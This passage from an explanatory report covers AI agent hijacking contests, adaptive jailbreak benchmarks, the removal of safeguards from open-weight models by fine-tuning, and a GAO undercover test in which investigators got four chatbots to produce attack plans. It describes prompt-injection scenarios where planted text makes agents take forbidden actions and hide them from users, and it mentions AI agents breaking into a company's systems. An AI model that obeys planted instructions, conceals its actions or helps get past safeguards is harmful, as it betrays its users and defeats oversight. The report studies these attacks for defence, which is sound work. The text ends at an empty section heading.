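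## Public contests to hijack AI agents

FAR.AI, AISI and Anthropic's bounty hunters all posed as users who wanted harmful help. But anyone who can write to the web pages, email or files that an AI agent reads can also attack it, even without an account. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. As Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gandalf the Red*, it has no programmatic way to tell commands from data, so whoever writes an email that the agent reads may be able to instruct it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this kind of attack agent hijacking.

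A hijacked agent acts with its user's accounts and permissions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Instructions planted in a marketing message make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. After a jailbreak, the attacker must still use the answer to cause harm, but a hijacked agent may cause harm before anyone reads its output.

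### The 2025 contest

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest sponsored by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The contest tested 22 models as agents in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes, and more than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model on every targeted behaviour.

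That total includes jailbreaks, in which participants attacked the agent in conversation as its user, as well as hijackings, in which they planted text in material the agent would read. Depending on the scenario, participants had to make the agent produce prohibited text, take a forbidden action or leak private data.

Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of 3.4%. The paper reports higher averages, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, probably because it divides by user sessions, which can contain many attempts. The gap between direct and indirect attacks was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose which attacks to try, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that planted text was especially effective at making agents take forbidden actions.

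Successful attacks often worked on other models too. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, co-author Andy Zou said 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models transferred best. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts succeeded in nearly 100% for most models.

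### The 2026 results on indirect injection

Gray Swan's next large agent contest, held in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Competing for a $40,000 prize pool, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and an AI grader judged that its final answer hid this from the user. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the model results, and Opus in 13. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so there was little sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

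The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One attack template, with minimal changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on the model that is hardest to hijack and expect it to work on many others. It might not work every time, since many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

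The second contest counted attempts instead of sessions, generally required concealment, and used different models and scenarios, so the drop from 27.1% in the first contest to 0.5–8.5% in the second is not evidence of progress.

The contest has since become a regular event. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, which it calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

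### What 15 rounds add to one

It is hard to separate learning from luck in a contest, because participants attack however they like. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) controlled both in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios presented at ICML, a machine learning conference. The attacker is a language model that sees how the defending model responded to each attempt and has up to 15 rounds to succeed. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

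| Defending model | Success in round one | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the revised paper. The conference abstract gives a slightly higher range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have raised it further.

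Repetition alone doesn't explain the rise. Attackers won only three of the 945 contests in round one. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent tries would succeed in less than 5% of contests, but the attackers succeeded in 11.4%. In a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one that couldn't won none with the same number of tries.

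Models also differ widely from one scenario to another, which the averages don't show. When Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with more trials, Opus gave away a secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in three. In the other scenario, which tested whether the model would accept forged authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 and Opus in none. A company choosing a model by its overall score could easily pick the one that is weaker at its own task.

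The defending models had no real tools, so the benchmark tests their written responses rather than their actions. Its attackers are also commercial models, which, unlike human attackers, sometimes refuse to attack.

### Scoring security and usefulness together

None of these success rates count the cost to ordinary users. Pfister and colleagues, at the security company Lakera, propose a score that combines security with usefulness:

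V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers who never succeed during a session. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of ordinary users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much usefulness matters.

Suppose one defence stops 90% of attackers and leaves 70% of ordinary sessions undisturbed, while another stops 75% and leaves 95% undisturbed. With λ at 0.5, the second defence scores higher, at 0.85 to 0.80. With λ at 0.2, the first scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.79. They tie when λ is 0.375. To use the formula, the developer has to choose λ explicitly.

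The attack data came from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. In a randomised version in late 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The researchers then tested a rule that closes a session after a set number of flagged prompts. With several defences combined and a limit of three flags, the rule stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the individual defences. It also closed more legitimate sessions, though the number depends heavily on who the users are. The researchers built the legitimate sessions from 60 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, so typical users would probably have fewer sessions closed.

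SCR misses some of the cost. Strict written instructions made the model's answers shorter and changed their content even when it refused nothing.

Closing sessions also works poorly against indirect injection. The session belongs to the victim, so closing it would lock the victim out, and the attacker could send another email.

### Why contest totals are not a rate of real attacks

The number of real hijackings depends on how many hostile texts agents read and how often such a text succeeds. Contests provide evidence only about the success rate. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents a day and each hostile one has a 0.5% chance of success. The agent would be hijacked about once every 200 days if one document in 10,000 were hostile, and about every other day if one in 100 were.

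Even the second quantity is hard to apply to real use. Prizes attract people who would otherwise have no reason to attack, and a few skilled participants produce many of the successes. Participants can also keep trying without being banned. In the indirect injection contest, they saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that some apply by default. They also chose the scenarios, and the coding scenarios, which they based on records of real work, had the lowest attack success rate.

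Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems right for an average attacker, who would know less and face more safeguards than the contestants did. But a well-funded group could prepare for longer than the contest lasted, or spread an attack over several turns, which the rules did not allow.

A 2026 challenge shows how much the set-up matters. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05% per attempt. The assistant had instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, and attackers had only one target. Google also suspended the assistant's account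 because of the volume of email, a limit that attackers did not face in the contests.

### The rates developers publish

The same model did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. The figures below are Anthropic's. VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 and for Opus 4.8's coding tests, and The Decoder reported those for the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
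|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 200 | 78.6%; 57.1% with safeguards |

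Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in one coding test, while 7% of single attempts succeeded against its successor, Opus 4.8, in another. These figures can't show whether the newer model was weaker or its attacker was stronger. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and the Gray Swan benchmark shows a clear improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

Anthropic also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test the company published.

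The number of attempts allowed can mislead readers if the reported success rate is for single attacks rather than the full set of attempts. In its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded with its improved safeguards. That figure is the share of attacks that worked, not the share of environments breached. If attempts were independent and each had a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would breach 76% of environments within 100 tries.

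### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the published defences they retested. One approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to restrict what it can do. For example, an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, even if an attacker hijacks the agent. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit an agent's powers and keep untrusted text from steering it.

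Some of these designs only slightly reduce the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites published results for two of them on AgentDojo. Progent's fixed rules cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. An agent using CaMeL, which keeps outside text from changing the agent's plan, completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

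Singh and Srinivasa's experiments show where such limits can fail. In some runs, they gave a coding agent harmless jobs, some of which involved sending a report to an approved service. In other runs, they planted instructions to leak a secret. When they cut off the agent's network access, they observed no harm from any attack. However, the agent completed only six of eight harmless runs in a first experiment and 12 of 24 in a second. They then let a separate program send requests to approved addresses. This let the reports through again, but it also let secrets out because the program checked only the destination of each request. Adding a check for known secrets preserved all the harmless work, but two attacks in the second experiment still got a secret out. The experiments used one small model and no adaptive attackers, so a determined attacker might find more gaps.

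Permissions are also an imprecise safeguard when the harmful action resembles the agent's normal work, as Gray Swan's organisers arranged in their second contest. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, and an attacker can hide a deadline using only that permission. The developer could require the user to confirm each action. This is reasonable for payments and deletions, but few people would carefully check hundreds of routine requests a day.

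## Open-weight models whose safeguards can be removed

The safeguards described so far run on computers that the attacker doesn't control. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can run it privately on suitable hardware.

Most layers of protection disappear once a model's weights are released. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, classifiers, monitoring and bans all depend on control over access to the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can't take back weights it has released. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to install it. Companies that run open-weight models for customers can add their own filters, but an attacker can avoid those companies.

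Once a model's weights are released, the only safeguards that remain are those in the weights themselves, mainly refusal training. Anyone who has the weights can undo that training by training the model further. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may also weaken the refusal training by accident.

### The 21-model study

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models. The University of Waterloo led the study with FAR.AI, the organisation behind the leaderboard. Two kinds of tampering imitated harmless adaptation, and seven were meant to remove the safeguards. For each kind, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers.

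The researchers scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. They measured general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They counted tampering only if the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under the most effective tampering. Those with seven or eight billion parameters and no added defences scored 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless adaptation also raised the scores, but by less.

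Differences between models were modest and followed no general rule. The chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for the base version, which had no chat training. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions usually ended up more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had less protection to lose.

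Because of the 10% limit, the study could not report a large loss of ability. Without the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B answered only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%, and a model that damaged would probably be little use to an attacker. But the study found that attackers don't have to accept such a loss. MMLU-Pro is a general test, however, so a tampered model could still have lost some of the specific skills that a harmful project needs.

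The university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models. None had more than eight billion parameters, so they were far smaller than the most capable open models. Some were base versions, and five were variants of a single Llama model. Brief tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar scores of 0.86 to 0.93. The study is strong evidence that refusal training does not survive tampering. It is weaker evidence that the tampered models are dangerous, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct and a small model may know little that is dangerous.

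AISI has compared open and closed models directly. The written summary of the talk by Davies describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies didn't give this figure in the talk and said only that there had been much less progress where attackers can change the weights. If the ratio refers to expert time, a bypass that takes five hours on a closed model would take 20 minutes on an open one. The ratio must depend heavily on which closed models AISI used, since AISI found some hosted models about as easy to bypass as open ones.

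### Training models to resist tampering

Some developers try to train models to refuse in a way that further training can't easily undo. TAR, an early attempt described in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), trains a model against simulated tampering. The paper reports tests against 26 kinds of attacker in biosecurity and calls tamper resistance tractable, but warns that the results varied with the type of attack.

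TAR performed worse in the 21-model study. It lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. The other four defended variants gave little or no protection against malicious tampering. One of them used Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues had also broken.

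Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They also tuned two of the defences against a deliberately weakened attack. Under that attack, one of the two, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. Such training may therefore help against careless or half-hearted tampering, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to a weak attack.

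Safeguards again appear stronger in developers' own tests than in independent ones. Hossain and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one small update to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the best methods withstand several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

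### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can filter dangerous information out of the training data so that a model never learns it and can't reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about biological threats. The researchers used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. In the strict version, they removed every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

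The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless data quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of those added safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

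This is the best result for any safeguard in the weights, but it has limits. The hostile training used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a well-funded attacker could go much further. The questions tested knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry out a harmful project. Filtered models could also answer correctly when someone supplied the missing information along with the question. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this until the researchers combined the supplied information with further training, which defeated every defence they tried. (If an attacker can easily find the information, though, the model adds less by repeating it.)

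Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming, and removing that knowledge would leave the developer with a worse product.

Developers can also measure how dangerous a model becomes if its safeguards fail. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models and reported that versions trained for harmful purposes did not reach its threshold for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such tests.

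### The substitution argument

If attackers can choose between models, they will use the most capable one whose safeguards they can get past. Let Kᵢ be the help that model i gives and cᵢ the cost of getting that help, including any bypass. An attacker with budget B then gets

K = max Kᵢ, over all models with cᵢ ≤ B

Stronger safeguards on the best model make it harder to misuse, but they reduce K only to the level of the next-best model the attacker has the resources to use. In the earlier invented example, a harmful project took 300 days without AI and 60 with an unprotected model. Suppose it would take 90 days with a slightly weaker open-weight model. Perfect safeguards on the better model would then delay the attacker by 30 days instead of 240.

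A hosted model with weak safeguards can also serve as the substitute. FAR.AI found one that it could jailbreak for about $58. But the developer of a hosted model can still repair its safeguards.

Open-weight developers can use the same reasoning to defend a release, since a new model adds little risk if equally capable models without safeguards already exist. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring this added risk, but warn that small increases can add up over many releases that each look acceptable.

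### How far behind the open models are

The argument is strongest when the substitute is nearly as good. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both measured the gap in hacking ability, CAISI in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is a Chinese developer whose GLM models have recently led the open-weight field. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks the gap.

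| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind comparable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

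The gap shows no clear trend. By AISI's estimate, it narrowed from 6 to 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. On a benchmark that tests how well models build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57%. An attacker who needed the best of these models would have given up much of that ability by switching to GLM-5.2.

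That advantage is temporary, but defenders have used some of the time it gives them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper, by Anthropic researchers, came out five months after that restricted release and reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

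Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but an outside test also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. The model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, as AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Z.ai had let vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights. Staged release gives defenders more time to prepare, but it doesn't make the safeguards harder to remove once the weights are public.

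These comparisons cover hacking and general ability, so they don't show how good a substitute open models are for someone planning a biological attack. If open-weight developers filtered their training data as O'Brien and colleagues did, their models might remain poor substitutes in biology even after catching up in other areas.

### The skill and hardware an attacker needs

The largest open models need data-centre hardware. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia's high-end chips. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, though being able to rent hardware makes this requirement less of an obstacle. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. These estimates use the developers' advertised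 prices, and an attacker who buys access from the developer loses the privacy of running the model independently. Attackers with smaller budgets can use models that run on consumer graphics cards, which Epoch AI found in 2025 matched the best models from a year or less before.

Removing a model's safeguards takes skill, but only one person or team has to do it, because novices can download the altered copy once it is published. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than 6,500 in July with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The count doesn't show how capable those models were.

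For some tasks, attackers don't need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits without an obviously malicious purpose.

### Whether attackers have switched

In early 2026, few criminals seem to have switched successfully to running their own models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* describes forum users who wanted to do so to avoid bans but found the models unreliable. They estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models remained more useful. However, these discussions predate GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Check Point notes that more capable attackers leave fewer traces on forums.

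Later evidence is mixed. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. This shows that serious attackers use DeepSeek's models, which are also available as open weights, but not that safeguards on other models drove them to DeepSeek, since Chinese groups may have other reasons to prefer a Chinese model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that other capable attackers were still using hosted Claude models in August 2026, though almost never the best-protected ones.

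The release of GLM-5.3 was a more direct test. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. More disclosures don't necessarily mean more attacks, because defenders also use these models to find flaws. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems.

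A developer can count the attackers it catches on its own service, but nobody has a comparable record for models running on private machines. Attackers could therefore commonly switch to open-weight models well before public evidence showed it.

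## The US Government Accountability Office's undercover test

Developers can monitor users and ban accounts on hosted models, but not on open-weight models that people run themselves. People who test hosted models, however, often don't face these measures. Anthropic's bounty hunters could trigger the classifiers repeatedly without losing access, and AISI attacked those classifiers from accounts exempt from bans. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, instead posed as ordinary customers and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks.

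GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the safeguards on all four platforms reacted, but that each platform still produced, in less than 12 hours, information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. GAO dated the report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November.

### How GAO set up the tests

GAO chose two scenarios after discussions with experts: an attack with explosives meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It picked the four platforms because they were the most used. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, Brinsa (2026) explains that GAO relied on an April 2026 survey and US web-traffic data.

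GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, which kept investigators from giving a company the scenario they expected it to fail. It labelled the platforms A to D and did not publish which company each letter stood for. Each platform faced only one scenario, so even someone who knew the letters could not tell whether a difference in results between scenarios came from the platforms or the tasks.

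The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with free accounts and later bought subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok to raise their usage limits.

Under the investigators' stopping rule, a test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Without a time limit, a success would mean little, because the testers would have kept going until they got one. Because the investigators stopped as soon as they got this information, the tests don't show whether a platform would have cut off a longer project.

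### Fixed prompts failed and improvised ones worked

The investigators started with prewritten prompts from NIST, academic studies and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. These failed on all four platforms, but the investigators succeeded on every platform after adapting to its answers, using what GAO calls common techniques.

GAO had in effect run a small static test followed by an adaptive one, with the same people and products. A developer that stopped after the static test would have reported a perfect score. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in laboratory tests of published defences, whereas GAO's investigators used products that anyone can sign up for.

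The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* says the platforms planned the attack "when asked to", but it omits the refusals and the hours of work that followed them.

GAO's figure of 12 hours is also hard to compare with the times AISI measured. GAO needed information for only a single plan, which is easier than finding the universal jailbreak AISI's specialists look for, but GAO's investigators had no inside knowledge of the safeguards. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

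### What GAO meant by "viable"

GAO defined information as viable if someone "would likely be able to carry out plans made with" it, as quoted by Brinsa. GAO was therefore judging whether someone could attempt the attack. The attack's success would also depend on traffic, weather and the police.

Most tests of safeguards judge only the text of an answer. FAR.AI's automated judges, for example, did not check whether answers were accurate. GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could safely check, and then checked them in the real world. Its investigators consulted a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies and a bomb squad commander. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the commander worked for the fire department of a major metropolitan area. The investigators visited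 suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying those materials would trigger reporting requirements.

The investigators did not build a device or attack anything, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. The evidence is therefore strongest on places and purchases, which investigators could check in person, and weaker on the technical steps, where GAO had to rely more on expert opinion. An expert reading instructions may fill small gaps without noticing, and a beginner might get stuck on them.

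GAO found mistakes in the plans. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions misplaced roads in one case and an overlooked obstacle in another. Brinsa adds that one platform chose a date when the suggested venue had no event. An attacker who checked the plan as GAO did would probably notice such errors, so they offer little protection against a careful person. Still, the output needed work from someone with reasonable judgement, and visiting a site gives other people a chance to notice the visitor.

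### When the suspensions and deletions came

GAO's summary table uses a single question to cover whether a platform denied requests, removed information or suspended the account, and the answer is yes for all four platforms. Combining these safeguards makes the answer less informative than it seems, because a refusal may delay an attacker by a minute, while a suspension can end the attempt.

According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error caused the deletions. By then the investigators had the information, and deleting a conversation does not remove copies the user has made.

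GAO's tests bear on the plausible claim that bans make repeated attempts harder. Several earlier tests could not examine this claim because the testers were exempt from bans. GAO's investigators used ordinary accounts and met refusals, but they still finished before any suspension that Brinsa describes. A late suspension might have mattered more if the user had needed weeks of help or if the company had also alerted the police. GAO's stopping rule prevented it from testing either possibility.

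### Scoring answers and scoring conversations

OpenAI said in its letter to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that all but three, or 99.1%, met its current policy. GAO still concluded that ChatGPT, like the others, had produced viable information for an attack.

Both statements can be true, partly because an attacker may need only a few harmful answers. Suppose one tester gets three harmful answers in a conversation with ten responses, and another gets the same three in a conversation with 325. The share of acceptable answers is 70% in the first conversation and 99.1% in the second, even though both testers got the same material. Each refusal raises that share, so the safeguards look better when an attacker keeps trying after being refused.

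The higher score does reflect harder work by the second tester. But if the 325 responses cover the whole test, they averaged at least one every 2.2 minutes. At that pace, a safeguard that adds a few hundred exchanges delays the attacker by a day or two.

Harmless answers can also add up to a harmful whole. Suppose a project needs 20 pieces of information, 17 of which people look up every day for innocent reasons. A grader who reads each answer separately would rightly accept those 17, but one who reads the entire conversation would see that one person had collected all 20 for a single purpose. The online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* states that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. If so, much of the help lay in selecting and assembling facts, which a grader who scores answers one at a time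 is likely to miss.

The two organisations also applied different standards. OpenAI judged responses against its own policy, under which a model should refuse when the "available context indicates illicit intent". If nothing in the conversation reveals the intent, an answer can comply with the policy and still help an attacker. OpenAI was also grading its own product, and an outside grader might count more or fewer than three failures.

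A score for whole conversations would measure whether the user got what the harmful project required. By that standard, GAO's investigators succeeded in all four tests. But such scoring takes much more work and judgement, because the grader has to know what the project needs and decide how complete a plan must be before it counts. A monitor that looks for the overall pattern will also have false positives, because people with legitimate reasons, such as security consultants and novelists, may collect many of the same facts. Even a conversation is only a rough substitute for a project, since one person can use several platforms.

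Developers have begun to monitor for patterns across conversations. OpenAI documents systems that do this for GPT-5.6, which was released after GAO's tests. GAO's result is a good reason to test those systems with long, realistic attempts instead of lists of single requests.

### How much four tests can show

According to ABC News, GAO tested each platform once. If the team had the same chance p of bypassing each platform's safeguards within 12 hours, its chance of succeeding in all four tests was p⁴, which is at least 5% for any p above about 47%. The results are therefore compatible with a team that fails about half the time. The evidence for any single platform is much weaker, because one success in one test is compatible with a chance as low as 5%. The tests show that a bypass was possible on all four platforms, but its reliability remains uncertain.

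All four results also depend on the skill of one team. The personas knew little about AI, but the people behind them were professional investigators who had read the published research and borrowed prompts from it. A persona changes what the platform can observe about the user without making the user less capable, so a real beginner might have given up or taken longer.

Unlike controlled trials of uplift, GAO's tests had no comparison group that planned the same attacks with only search engines and books. GAO's contrast between hours and "weeks or months" is therefore an informed estimate, and the tests can't show how much the platforms added.

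The choice of scenarios also limits how far the result generalizes. AISI found that developers have concentrated their safeguards on biology, and many facts about explosives and electrical equipment have ordinary uses. Someone seeking a biological weapon might have needed longer to get past the four platforms' safeguards, or might have failed.

The products have also changed since GAO's tests. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and since the spring Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. FAR.AI's July leaderboard is a partial update because it covered explosives, and for that topic FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks only for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But FAR.AI used fixed attacks, and fixed prompts had also failed on all four platforms in GAO's tests. The good results for Claude and GPT are therefore weak evidence that either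 would now withstand an investigator who improvises.

GAO concluded that misuse of the technology is a "growing risk". That may well be right, but a single round of tests can't show that the risk is growing.

### What covert testing adds

A covert tester attacks the product that customers use, with its model, filters, monitoring and account rules all in place. When developers cooperate with testers, they choose which version the testers receive. Developers can also decline to cooperate. OpenAI, for example, describes its agreements with the US and UK institutes as voluntary. GAO gave the companies no notice, so they could not tighten their filters before the test or tell staff to watch particular accounts.

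Covert testing would have been useful for GPT-5.5, whose repaired safeguards AISI could not verify. A tester with an ordinary account would have attacked the version OpenAI had released.

Covert testing also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't see which safeguard caused a refusal, as GAO's uncertainty about the deleted chats shows. They also can't compare an answer with what the same model would produce without safeguards. The developer can't start fixing a weakness until the testers disclose it. AISI's specialists have inside access, so they are much better placed to find out why a safeguard failed and help fix it. Covert testing is better suited to checking afterwards whether the fix works for ordinary users.

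According to ABC News, GAO withheld some results and details of the models to prevent misuse. Withholding the plans and the investigators' methods seems reasonable. The case for not linking results to companies is less obvious, since FAR.AI published results by model, and customers can't tell whether one platform resisted for much longer than the others.

### The companies' replies

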